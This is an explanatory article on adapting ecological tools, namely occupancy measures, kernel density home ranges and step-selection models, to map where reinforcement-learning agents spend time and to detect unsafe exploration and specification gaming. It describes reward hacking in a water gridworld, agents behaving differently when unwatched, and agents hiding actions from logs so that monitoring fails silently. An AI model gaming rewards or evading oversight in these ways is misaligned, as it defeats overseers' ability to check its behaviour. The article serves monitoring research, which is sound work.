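# State-visitation maps for detecting unsafe exploration and specification gaming

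## What a state-visitation map is and what it is asked to reveal

A state-visitation map shows how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, divides its time among the situations it can reach. Ecologists have drawn such maps for animals for more than half a century. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers use an exact mathematical version, the occupancy measure, mainly in proofs and training algorithms. The two lines of work have had little contact. Combining them might help with AI safety, because several of the failures that worry safety researchers involve an agent spending time where its designers did not want it, which may not show in its total score.

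### Counting visits on a small grid

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in some state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it can involve chance. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds a set of safety tests from very simple cases, grids of at most ten by ten cells in which the agent moves left, right, up or down. This section uses a smaller grid.

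In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid with two rows of three cells. From left to right, the bottom row contains the start, a pool of water that damages the robot, and the goal. The top row is dry. A move into the goal earns 1 point and immediately returns the robot to the start; every other move earns nothing. The trip takes two moves through the water and four along the top row. At the start, the policy goes up with probability 0.8 and right, into the water, with probability 0.2, then continues along that route to the goal.

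In ten typical trips, the robot takes the dry route around the water eight times and goes through the water twice. That makes 36 moves: ten from the start, eight from each dry cell and two from the water. Dividing each cell's count by 36 gives the map.

| Cell | Moves begun there in ten trips | Share of time | Occupancy measure (discount 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0.278 | 0.319 |
| Top left | 8 | 0.222 | 0.230 |
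| Top middle | 8 | 0.222 | 0.207 |
| Top right | 8 | 0.222 | 0.186 |
| Water | 2 | 0.056 | 0.057 |

The last column differs from plain counting because reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to events further in the future. A discount factor γ, somewhere between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a visit at step *t* counts for γ to the power *t*. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the occupancy measure of a policy π by an expression equivalent to

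$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\right].$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the factor in front makes the entries add up to 1. Summing over actions gives the figure for each state, as in the table.

Discounting gives more weight on the map to wherever the agent begins, though often not much more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has a two-state example about replacing an engine, in which the best policy spends 0.6667 of its time in the first state by plain counting and 0.6897 with discounting.

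### From the map to the score

What an agent trains to maximise is its expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues scale the return by the same factor 1 − γ, and it then takes a very short form:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The expected reward at step *t* is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's probability at that step times its reward. Discounting these expected rewards and adding them over all steps gives the expected return, which is therefore the sum of the rewards weighted by the occupancy measures in the map. In the grid, only moves from the top right cell and from the water enter the goal, and they contribute 0.186 and 0.057 to the return, for a total of about 0.24.

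Any other quantity that depends only on the current state and action works the same way. If each move the robot begins in the water adds 1 to its hazard cost, the expected hazard cost is 0.057, which can be read from the table without examining any trajectories. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that the occupancy measure fully determines the return wherever the return exists, even for policies with memory.

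This holds for the exact map. If an estimated map misplaces 1% of the agent's time, the hazard cost calculated from it can be off by as much as 0.01, which may be more than the entire expected cost of a rare accident. If the cost depends on what the agent does in a state, such as pressing a switch, calculating it requires a map of states and actions together, not just positions.

The identity can't be used to recover a map from a score, because very different maps can produce the same score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call this *equifinality*, a term from the behavioural sciences. One of their examples is a controller by Seyde and colleagues (2021) that only ever switches its motors fully on or fully off. It matches conventional controllers on standard benchmarks but could wreck the hardware on a physical robot, which is the basic reason to look at behaviour as well as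 reward.

### What the map leaves out

Even a perfect map can miss violations that depend on the order of events. Laroche and colleagues prove that for any policy with memory, under a mild condition that always holds when γ is below 1, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. When states and actions are finite, the memoryless policy takes each action in each state as often as the original policy takes it there on average.

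Their example has one state and two actions, one that repeats and one that ends the episode. Suppose the first action checks a gauge, the second opens a valve, and a safety rule requires nine checks before opening. A policy that counts to nine obeys the rule every time. Without discounting, its map is 90 per cent checks and 10 per cent valve. A memoryless policy that opens the valve with probability one tenth at every step also averages nine checks per run, and its map is identical. But it opens the valve without checking in one run out of ten, and it checks fewer than nine times in about 61 per cent of runs.

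*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows a related limit on reward. Some tasks, including some preferences between whole trajectories, cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One example has two states with two actions in each. The designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states, which is something like allowing either of two shortcuts but never both. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal makes the forbidden one optimal too. According to *AutoQD* (2025), memoryless policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one under standard assumptions when the agent observes the full state, so someone comparing maps could still pick out the forbidden policy, even though averaging a reward over each map cannot rule it out while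 keeping the other three equally optimal.

The usual way to capture order is to include some history in the state. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) defines an occupancy measure over state, action and next state, which captures one step of order. In a Markov decision process, that adds nothing about the policy, because the environment's rules already determine how often each next state follows. More memory has to go into the state itself, and *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* notes that robotics researchers already treat recent actions as part of the state. If the state in the valve example includes the number of checks so far, the map shows valves opening at a count of zero. But remembering just the last three moves turns the grid's five cells into as many as 320 states, and each one needs enough visits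 for a decent estimate.

Learning causes a different difficulty because, as Laroche and colleagues point out, an agent that changes its policy between episodes has no single occupancy measure. A map can still be drawn from all the episodes pooled together, but it averages early mistakes with later caution and may not describe any policy the agent ever followed. Nor does a map show why an agent visited a state. A robot that has not yet learned that water does damage and a robot that wades because wading earns reward can produce the same visit frequency in the water cell.

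### The ecologist's version

The animal counterpart developed from the concept of a home range. *Clarifying space use concepts in ecology* (Alston, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces this concept to Burt, who defined the home range as the area an animal covers in its normal feeding, mating and care of young. Some twenty-five years later, Jennrich and Turner introduced the term *utilization distribution* for its probabilistic form, a density over locations. Ecologists often confuse where an animal went while it was being tracked with where it would go in the long run if its behaviour stayed the same, and Alston and colleagues separate the two. The long-run distribution is closer to an agent's map, since both describe what a fixed way of moving eventually produces.

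| Ecology | Reinforcement learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Agent | Engineers can copy an agent, reset it and run it again |
| Habitat | States of the environment | Ecologists describe places by features such as food density or snow depth |
| Utilization distribution | Occupancy measure | The utilization distribution has no discounting and leaves out actions |
| Habitat selection | Policy | Selection is a preference relative to what was available |

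The last row has the most mathematics behind it. Florko, Togunov and colleagues (2024), in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations*, express the distribution of use as selection multiplied by availability, rescaled to add up to 1. An animal that spends 80 per cent of its time in forest shows no preference for forest if forest is 80 per cent of what it can reach. For single steps, availability becomes a movement kernel, which describes how the animal would move if it had no preferences.

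Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, arrive at nearly the same formula from the other side. They treat guppies in a tank as agents in a Markov decision process and infer from their movements what the fish value. In their model the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

$$p^*(j\mid i)=\frac{\bar p_{ij}\,e^{-\gamma v_j}}{\sum_k \bar p_{ik}\,e^{-\gamma v_k}},$$

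where $\bar p_{ij}$ is the probability of that move in the absence of any costs and $v_j$ is the expected future cost from *j* onwards. Baseline movement times an exponential preference, divided by the total over the alternatives, is also the form of a step-selection model. The guppies turned out to value staying with the group more than heading for shelter.

Burt excluded from the home range "occasional sallies outside the area, perhaps exploratory in nature". That is sensible for an ecologist deciding how much land a species needs. But someone watching a learning robot may most need to see those occasional sallies, so a method that smooths them away would be unsuitable.

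*Occupancy* means a share of time in reinforcement learning, but in ecology it refers to whether a species is present at a site at all. Site-occupancy models allow for surveys that miss a species that is present. *Shifting Heights?*, a resurvey of alpine marmots after forty years, uses such a model, with at least two surveys in each period so that the researchers can estimate how often a survey misses marmots that are there. *Estimating Distribution of Hidden Objects with Drones* applies the idea to a grid of 900 cells surveyed three times. Each cell is either occupied or empty and has its own probability of being occupied, so all 900 probabilities could be close to 1, whereas an occupancy measure over the same cells must sum to 1. The water cell in the small grid above has an occupancy measure of 0.057, but it would count as occupied in a site-occupancy model.

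### Three kinds of failure to look for

Unsafe exploration is harmful or hazardous behaviour by an agent while it tries actions to learn. Leike and colleagues want agents to respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as afterwards. A state-visitation map shows unsafe exploration as time spent in hazardous states, but only if someone has marked the hazards and drawn separate maps for successive stages of training.

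Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective while failing the intended one. Leike and colleagues build this gap into their test environments by giving each one a reward that the agent sees and a performance function that it does not. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, on which the agent trains, from the true reward, which its designers intended. They define reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved.

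The water grid satisfies this definition. Let the true reward be the points minus the charge for wading, and let the base policy always take the dry route. That policy never enters the water, so the proxy and true reward agree in every state it visits, and it earns 0.21 on both. Training on points alone produces a policy that takes the water route, which earns 0.47 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The trained policy's map shows it spending 0.47 of its discounted time in the water, while the base policy's map shows none. An observer who had never thought of charging for water could see this shift, but would still have to judge whether it was bad.

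An agent may also behave differently when oversight is absent. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. A map that pools all trips can miss the change. Suppose a supervisor watches five of the ten trips in the grid, and the robot stays dry on all five but wades on two of the other five. The totals are the same as in the first table, eight dry trips and two wet ones. Only separate maps for watched and unwatched trips show the difference, so the record has to include whether the supervisor was present on each trip.

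Three methods from ecology answer different questions about such records. A kernel density estimate shows where the agent spends its time by placing a small bump on every recorded point and averaging the bumps. A step-selection model shows what attracts or repels the agent by comparing each step it took with others available at that moment. A site-occupancy model estimates whether the agent ever used a state or behaved in a certain way, accounting for the chance that any one monitor misses it.

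### How far the borrowing has gone

Individual tools from ecology have been used to study artificial agents. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, come closest to treating an artificial agent as a field biologist would. They analyse the spread of simulated foragers' positions, their return visits and their paths, and run regressions on their choices. They describe mature methods of behavioural analysis as underused in deep RL, but their published toolkit includes no kernel home range, step-selection model or site-occupancy model. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tests learning agents against the marginal value theorem, ecology's rule for when a forager should leave a dwindling patch of food, but it is not about safety.

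Two studies from 2026 do aim at oversight. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses kernel density estimates to find what one group of coding agents does more than others, which led to a loophole in a benchmark. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture, a relative of site-occupancy modelling, to count actions missing from every log. In a test with real losses of log records, the 95 per cent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, with 23 others excluded for integrity problems. In simulations where the chance of losing a record depended on the action, as it would if an agent hid particular actions, coverage fell as low as 0.187 and the output gave no warning.

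Researchers also use machine learning to study animals. Besides the guppy study, *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* uses it to recover the strategies behind animals' recorded behaviour. Cherep and colleagues propose a research agenda for a full science of AI behaviour, modelled partly on the study of animals. No published study seems to have applied kernel density, step-selection and site-occupancy models together to the safety of an artificial agent, so the combination remains a proposal.

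## Kernel density maps: lessons from 369 tracked animals

Counting visits to each cell works when there are few cells and the agent keeps returning to them. But a robot crossing a warehouse floor, or a gazelle crossing a steppe, almost never occupies exactly the same point twice, so nearly every recorded position would have a count of one. Kernel density estimation instead spreads each recorded position over its neighbourhood. Worton (1989) introduced the method to ecology in *Kernel Methods for Estimating the Utilization Distribution in Home-Range Studies*, which estimated utilization distributions from "a random sample" of an animal's locations, although tracking data and agent logs are rarely random samples.

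### A bump on every recorded position

For positions $X_1,\dots,X_n$ with *d* coordinates each, the estimated density at a point *x* is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n\,h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right).$$

The kernel *K* is a bump with total volume 1, often a bell curve, and the bandwidth *h* sets the bump's width. Each recorded position contributes 1/*n* of the total probability, and the density is high wherever many bumps overlap. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, notes that the error depends heavily on the bandwidth and very little on the shape of the bump.

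The Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes *Density Estimation* illustrate the effect of bandwidth with 1,000 draws from a density that has five narrow spikes on top of a broad hump. A bandwidth of 0.05 recovers the spikes, while 0.005 gives a jagged curve full of accidental peaks and 0.5 smooths the spikes away. An agent that keeps returning to one small spot would produce a similar spike, so too much smoothing can hide odd behaviour.

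Most researchers choose the bandwidth with a rule. The simplest rule assumes the density is roughly bell-shaped and, in two dimensions, gives $h=\sigma n^{-1/6}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the positions along each axis, so the bumps get narrower as the number of positions grows. Least-squares cross-validation leaves out one position at a time and picks the bandwidth at which the remaining positions best predict the missing ones. According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, this method chooses a bandwidth of zero when the data contain ties. That could cause trouble for artificial agents, since a robot waiting at its charging dock logs the same position repeatedly.

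Ecologists usually reduce the finished density to a contour. The intensity of space use varies within an animal's home range, which *Intensity of space use reveals conditional sex‐specific effects*, a study of lynx, defines as the smallest area that accounts for a chosen share of the animal's use. To find this area, ecologists rank places from highest density to lowest and add up their probabilities until the total reaches that share. They usually choose 95 per cent, often with a 50 per cent contour for the core.

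The choice of contour level matters more for safety work than for land planning. In the small grid of the previous section, the four dry cells hold 94.4 per cent of the robot's moves, so a 95 per cent contour only just includes the water cell, while a 90 per cent contour, the level used in the lynx study, leaves it out. A hazard that the agent enters 1 per cent of the time will normally lie outside both. It would be better to keep the whole density and read off the probability over the hazard, although the estimate is weakest there. By Chen's variance formula, the relative error at a point is inversely proportional to the square root of the density, so a place with a hundredth of the peak density has ten times the relative error of the peak.

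### How 10,000 positions can hold 20 observations

The formula works best when the positions are independent draws from the same distribution. But an animal or a robot can only move so far between readings, so each position is close to the previous one. Statisticians call this dependence autocorrelation.

Silva, Fleming and colleagues (2022), in *Autocorrelation-informed home range estimation*, measure the information in a track by its effective sample size, roughly

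$$N\approx \frac{T}{\tau},$$

where *T* is the length of the record and τ is the average time the animal takes to cross its home range. Take a robot with a log of 10,000 steps and a correlation time of 500 steps. Its log holds about 10,000/500 = 20 independent observations.

The figure of 20 applies only to the size of the range. Suppose the correlation between two positions *s* steps apart is $e^{-s/\tau}$ and the positions follow a bell curve. The variance of the positions, which sets the area of the range, is then about as uncertain as it would be with *T*/τ independent positions, or 20 here. The average position is as uncertain as it would be with *T*/(2τ) independent positions, or 10 here, and both numbers are far below 10,000.

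An ordinary kernel estimate makes the range too small here. Its bandwidth rule uses all 10,000 positions, which gives a bandwidth of 0.22σ instead of the 0.61σ appropriate for 20 observations. The bumps are therefore nearly three times too narrow and stay close to the path the robot happened to take. A short record also tends to understate σ, since the robot has not yet been everywhere it goes, and this shrinks the estimated range further.

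Recording more often does not help. If the robot logged its position ten times per step, there would be 100,000 positions but still only about 20 independent observations, and the rule would shrink the bumps further. In *Rigorous home-range estimation*, Fleming, Calabrese and colleagues (2014) report that as the sampling rate of tracking data rises, the conventional range estimate shrinks and becomes less accurate, even as its confidence interval tightens.

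This was a smaller problem when Worton wrote. Silva and colleagues explain that in the 1980s ecologists had to locate radio-collared animals by hand, so the gaps between readings were usually long enough for most of the correlation to fade. GPS collars shortened those gaps. One of their examples is a jaguar with 363 recorded locations over three months and an effective sample size of about 3.1. Even long gaps don't guarantee independent locations. In *Shelter Distribution and Type Affect Space Use of a Desert Reptile*, researchers located tortoises every five or six days on average, and only 6 of the 18 tracks passed as independent.

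The crude remedy is to discard data. *Effects of body size on estimation of mammalian area requirements* keeps one position every 3τ, by which time about 95 per cent of the correlation has decayed. For the robot, that means keeping one position every 1,500 steps, which leaves six or seven positions from the whole log.

### Fitting the movement before drawing the map

In *Rigorous home range estimation with movement data* (2015), Fleming, Fagan and colleagues derived a kernel estimator that uses all the data without requiring the observations to be independent. The analyst first fits a model of how the animal moves, then chooses the bandwidth that would minimise the error if positions were correlated as the model describes. For the robot, this would still produce 10,000 bumps, but each would be close to the width suited to 20 observations.

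Silva and colleagues describe three candidate movement models. In the simplest, positions are independent. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, random pushes move the animal while a steady pull draws it back towards a centre, and the correlation between positions decays exponentially with the time between them. The third model adds momentum, so an animal heading north tends to continue north for a while. A standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters selects the model. If it selects the independent model, the result is an ordinary kernel estimate, so the only drawback of the more general method is the extra computing time.

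The correction can be very large. For the Mongolian gazelle with the longest record, the 2014 abstract gives a range of 350,000 to 800,000 square kilometres with the new method and 46,000 to 53,000 with the conventional one. The new interval is wide because the animal had crossed its range only a few times. Nobody knew the gazelle's true range, so this comparison doesn't show which estimate was better.

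Simulations can show how accurate a range estimate is, because the true range is known. Silva and colleagues simulated animals that crossed their range about once a day, with positions recorded hourly for periods of 1 to 4,096 days. They repeated each setting 400 times and measured how much closer each version came to the true area than an ordinary kernel estimate did.

| Improvement over ordinary estimate | Fewer than 32 crossings | 32 to 512 crossings | More than 512 crossings |
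|---|---|---|---|
| Original autocorrelated estimator | 51.3% | −31.3% | −78.4% |
| With area correction | 42.6% | 48.3% | 36.4% |
| With area correction and less biased model fitting | 59.8% | 52.9% | 40.4% |

The numbers in the first row are negative because the original method did worse than the one it was meant to replace once an animal had crossed its range more than 32 times. It did worse because smoothing spreads a distribution out. For a bell-shaped range with σ known, bumps of width *h* multiply the area by $1+h^2/\sigma^2$, or about 1.37 at 20 independent observations. Ordinary estimates have a milder form of the same fault, which their too-narrow bumps partly hide. Fleming and Calabrese published a correction in 2017 that pulls the contours back in, and it is now the default in the standard software.

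These simulated animals moved according to the third model, which is one of those the method fits, so the test favored the method. An artificial agent may move quite differently. For example, a robot that patrols a fixed loop returns close to its old position after every lap, so its correlations rise and fall, whereas in all three models they fade or are absent. Anyone using the method on such a log would need a movement model that reproduces this pattern.

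### The test on 369 animals

Noonan, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *An analysis of autocorrelation and bias in home range estimation*, ran the largest comparison on real animals, using GPS tracks of 369 individuals from 27 species on five continents. They tested kernel estimates with four ways of choosing the bandwidth: the bell-curve rule, Silverman's related rule of thumb, least-squares cross-validation, and the autocorrelated method. They also tested two methods that draw polygons around the recorded points. Only the autocorrelated estimator allowed for dependence between positions.

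The true range of a real animal is unknown, so Noonan and colleagues tested how well each estimate predicted new positions. They split every track in half, drew the contour from one half and counted how many positions from the other half fell inside it. A 95 per cent contour should contain 95 per cent of them. The autocorrelated estimator's 95 per cent contours contained a median of 95.3 per cent, and its 50 per cent contours contained a median of 50.1 per cent. Conventional methods produced ranges that were too small, especially when the effective sample size was low. On average, the autocorrelated ranges were twice as large as the conventional ones. Silva and colleagues, who also draw on this study, put the average underestimate at a factor of about 2 to 13, depending on the method and the bandwidth rule.

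The study also shows that a raw count of positions can be misleading. Of the 369 datasets, 72 per cent had more than 1,000 recorded positions, but only 4 per cent had an effective sample size above 1,000, and 30 per cent had one below 30. According to Silva and colleagues, 368 of the 369 tracks were strongly autocorrelated.

This is good evidence that ignoring autocorrelation biases a map and that modelling it removes most of the bias. It is weaker evidence about any single map, because a median of 95.3 per cent is compatible with many individual contours being much too large or too small, and an error in either direction is hard to avoid with only three or four range crossings. Silva and colleagues advise tracking an animal for many times as long as it takes to cross its range, even if that means recording less often to save the battery. For a robot, the equivalent is a longer run with a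 coarser log. *Too Few, Too Many, or Just Right?*, a guide to sample sizes for tracking projects, notes that methods relying on independence are still prevalent.

### Where the agent went and where it will go

Alston and colleagues give exact definitions of the two distributions that they want ecologists to keep apart. For an animal whose habits do not change, the range distribution is the probability density of its location at an arbitrary time, without reference to any particular recorded position:

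$$p_{\text{range}}(r)=p(r,t)=p(r)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The occurrence distribution is conditional on the record. It averages, over the tracking period from $t_1$ to $t_n$, the probability that the animal was at *r* given where the collar placed it before and after:

$$p_{\text{occ}}(r)=\frac{1}{t_n-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_n}p(r,t\mid \text{data})\,dt.$$

A kernel density estimate targets the range distribution, which extrapolates from the recorded positions and is suited to predicting where an agent will go. To reconstruct where the agent went, the appropriate target is the occurrence distribution, which fills the gaps between recorded positions. The Brownian bridge estimates this distribution by modeling the possible random paths between each recorded position and the next.

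Range and occurrence estimates behave very differently as data improve. Alston and colleagues illustrate this with a fisher, a North American relative of the marten, whose collar recorded its position about every two minutes for 19 days. They thinned the record to as few as two positions a day and then restored it step by step. The estimated range stayed about the same size, but the occurrence area shrank rapidly because it measures uncertainty about the animal's path, which the added positions reduced. With a perfect, continuous record, the occurrence area would shrink to the path, which has no area.

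Software logs are often close to that limit. If a simulator records every state an agent enters, we can search the log for hazardous states without using an estimator. Occurrence methods become useful when the record has gaps. For example, if a robot's position is recorded once a minute, they can help estimate whether it cut through a restricted area between recordings. Forecasting what the agent will do next month is a different task, which requires more than a complete log of last month.

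Confusing range estimates with occurrence estimates leads to bad tests as well as bad maps. When Alston and colleagues repeated the half-and-half test on the same 369 animals, range estimates contained about the right share of later positions, whatever the sampling rate. Occurrence estimates contained too few, and did worst when positions were sampled often and the animal had crossed its range only a few times. Yet occurrence estimates do well when the held-out positions come from within the same period, because every missing position lies between two known ones. Alston and colleagues think such tests gave ecologists the false impression that tighter ranges are better. Someone evaluating a map of an agent could easily make the same mistake by holding out random steps from a log. The held-out data should come from a separate run, or from a later part of the same run that is far enough away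 to be no longer correlated with the first part.

### Restarting the agent

Artificial agents can often avoid the problem of small effective sample sizes that field biologists face. An engineer can reset a simulated agent and run it a thousand times, while an ecologist has to wait for a gazelle to cross its range again.

Restarting gives exact random samples from the occupancy measure if each episode stops with probability 1 − γ at every step and the state and action at the stopping point are recorded. The chance of stopping at step *t* is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which is the weight the occupancy measure gives to step *t*, so each episode yields one independent draw from the map. With γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so 10,000 steps yield about 100 draws.

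But these draws come from a map weighted towards the start. The robot with a correlation time of 500 steps has barely left its starting area after 100. To learn where it spends its time in the long run, each episode would have to last until the robot's position hardly depended on where it started, say 1,500 steps. A hundred independent positions would then take 150,000 steps, and one continuous run of that length would have an effective sample size of about 300. Restarting therefore gives no more information per step about long-run behaviour. It does let many copies run at once, and separate runs can reveal places that a single run would never reach, for instance if the agent settles in whichever of two rooms it enters first.

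The gain is easiest to see for rare hazards. If *N* independent observations contain no visit to a hazard, the data are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a visiting rate of up to $1-0.05^{1/N}$. This limit is 0.03 per cent for 10,000 independent observations and 14 per cent for 20. A log of 10,000 correlated steps with no visits could therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though the exact limit depends on how quickly visits to that hazard lose their correlation. A thousand independent episodes without an incident would lower the limit on the share of episodes with an incident to 0.3 per cent.

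Restarting an agent adds new information only if the episodes can differ. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic and every episode begins in the same state, a thousand episodes will all follow the same path. Many agents that matter for safety also cannot start over, so their records look more like the gazelle's. A robot in a hospital wears out its parts and changes the habits of the people around it, and an agent with access to a company's files changes those files.

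### Two coordinates, not hundreds

Every example so far has had two coordinates. The state of an artificial agent usually has more, and kernel estimates deteriorate quickly as coordinates are added. The average squared error of the estimate, summed over the whole space, is approximately

$$\text{error}\approx\frac{A}{4}\,h^4+\frac{B}{n\,h^d}.$$

The first term is the damage from smoothing, where *A* depends on how sharply the true density bends. The second is random noise from having few points under each bump, where *B* depends on the kernel. Wider bumps increase the first and reduce the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero gives $h^{d+4}=dB/(An)$, so the best bandwidth shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. Putting that back into the formula makes both terms, and hence the error, proportional to

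$$n^{-4/(d+4)}.$$

In two dimensions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of data points, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data. In 100 dimensions, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/26), so halving it takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much. According to a theorem in the Carnegie Mellon notes, no estimator can beat this rate across all densities with the same degree of smoothness.

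Silverman's 1986 textbook *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* tabulates the number of independent observations needed to bring the relative mean squared error at the peak of a standard normal density below 0.1, with the best possible bandwidth. The last column here follows from the rate above.

| Coordinates | Observations needed (Silverman) | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
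|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 19 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 67 | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 768 | 4.8 times |
| 8 | 43,700 | 8 times |
| 10 | 842,000 | 11.3 times |

The same calculation for 20 coordinates gives about 20 trillion. *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation* (2015) cites a similar comparison, in which an estimate in ten dimensions needs more than a million observations to be as accurate as one from 50 observations in a single dimension.

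These are counts of independent observations, so the two problems compound. The robot's 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 20 independent observations, which just meets Silverman's standard for a position on a floor. Adding the robot's speed as a third coordinate raises the requirement to 67, well beyond what the steps provide. The standard is also lenient, because it concerns the peak of a smooth density, while hazards tend to lie in the thinly visited parts.

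Both ways around this problem depend on the data having some simplifying structure. If the coordinates are independent, the joint density is the product of one-dimensional densities, each of which is easy to estimate. That will rarely suit safety work, where the concern is often a combination, such as high speed close to people. The second way works if the states fill only a small part of the space. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that data with many coordinates often lie near a curve or surface of much lower dimension, and advises never ignoring this in practice. For example, the states of a seven-jointed robot arm performing one task may lie close to a curve. Researchers who estimate densities of embedded text rely on some compression of this kind, and have to show that it preserves the behaviour they care about.

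It is often simplest to choose two or three coordinates by hand. A map of floor position can show a robot drifting towards a staircase, but not that it is carrying its load too high. Even for floor position, a kernel estimate is inaccurate near sharp edges, because kernels centred beside a wall or a drop assign some density to the other side.

### When behaviour changes

A range distribution forecasts an animal's future positions only if its movement process is stationary, meaning that the probabilities do not change over time. Alston and colleagues state that 95 per cent of future positions will fall inside the 95 per cent range as long as the movement process stays the same. Silva and colleagues list migrating and nomadic animals among the cases where the kernel methods fail, and advise against using any home-range estimator on an animal that does not stay within a range.

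Ecologists check for this before they draw a map, usually with a semi-variogram, which plots half the average squared distance between positions against the time separating them. If an animal keeps to a range, the curve climbs and then levels off, because two positions a month apart are no further from each other than two positions a week apart. If the animal wanders, the curve keeps climbing. *Home Range and Habitat Selection of the Endangered Red Goshawk* begins its analysis with this check. Most of the birds' curves levelled off clearly, and the researchers examined the doubtful ones individually.

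A learning agent breaks the condition because its policy changes during training. A map pooled over the whole training run therefore blends different policies, and a map of the first half leaves out any loophole the agent finds in the second. Neither a different bandwidth nor a large effective sample size corrects for this, because the early positions are accurate observations of a policy the agent no longer follows.

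An engineer can freeze the policy at intervals during training, run each frozen copy many times without further learning, and draw a separate map for each. Each map then describes one fixed policy, and the sequence shows how behaviour changed. The maps don't show what happened during training itself, including accidents caused by random exploratory actions that the engineer switches off for these runs, so finding unsafe exploration still requires searching the training log.

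The half-and-half test of Noonan and colleagues could also serve as an alarm. If a map drawn from one period has proved reliable on earlier data, and its 95 per cent contour then contains only 60 per cent of the next period's positions, the agent's behaviour or its surroundings have probably changed. With an effective sample size of 20, such a drop might still be partly due to chance, so the alarm needs long records or many runs. It would also miss a change confined to a small part of the map. For example, an agent that began spending 2 per cent of its time in a new and dangerous place might barely change the share of positions inside the contour.

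## Step-selection models: elk moving among wolves

A kernel density map shows where an animal spends its time, but not whether the animal seeks out a place or just lives near it. Step-selection models are meant to distinguish the two by comparing each move the animal made with other moves it could have made at that moment. In *Wolves Influence Elk Movements*, Fortin, Beyer and colleagues (2005) developed what became the usual way to fit these models, and used it to study how elk in Yellowstone National Park respond to wolves.

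### What thirteen elk chose

While wolves were absent from Yellowstone, between 1927 and 1995, hardly any young aspens grew into full-sized trees, largely because elk ate them. After the wolves returned, researchers counted fewer elk droppings where wolves were common. Fortin and colleagues tested two explanations. Elk might avoid areas with many wolves, or they might travel through those areas as before but choose different cover.

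The researchers followed 13 female elk whose GPS collars recorded a position every five hours in winter. A step is the straight line between two successive positions. They paired each of the 7,600 observed steps with 200 random steps from the same starting point, drawing the lengths and turning angles from the records of the other elk. This kept an animal's own habits from defining what it could have done. They also made a kernel density map of each wolf pack's winter positions and averaged the maps into an index, which ran from 0 (no wolves) to about 1.4.

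The first explanation failed because elk were no less likely to take a step through an area with many wolves. The winter kernel maps of elk and wolves also look very similar. The elk's choice of cover did change, but anyone comparing only those maps might have concluded that elk ignore wolves. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows the odds of a step ending in aspen or conifer forest relative to an equally available, otherwise identical step ending on open ground.

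| Wolf index along the step | Aspen | Conifer forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.29 |

With no wolves around, aspen was the elk's favourite cover. At high wolf use it was the least favoured and conifer forest came first.

The evidence for this switch is moderate. Successive steps by the same elk were correlated for about three days, so Fortin and colleagues divided the record into 94 independent blocks and calculated standard errors from those. Some of these standard errors were about twice as large as they would have been if every step were treated as independent. After this correction, the *p*-value was 0.03 for the decline in the elk's preference for aspen and 0.06 for the rise in their preference for conifer forest.

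### Movement times preference

Michelot, Klappstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration*, write the model as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\phi(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta\cdot h(y)}}{\int \phi(z\mid x)\,e^{\beta\cdot h(z)}\,dz}.$$

Here *x* is the present location and *y* is a possible next one. The movement kernel φ gives the probability of each move on featureless ground, so it reflects how far and how straight the animal tends to travel. The list *h*(*y*) holds the features of the step, such as the cover at its end or the steepness along the way, and each feature has a coefficient in β. Dividing by the integral of the same product over all locations the animal might have moved to makes the probabilities sum to 1.

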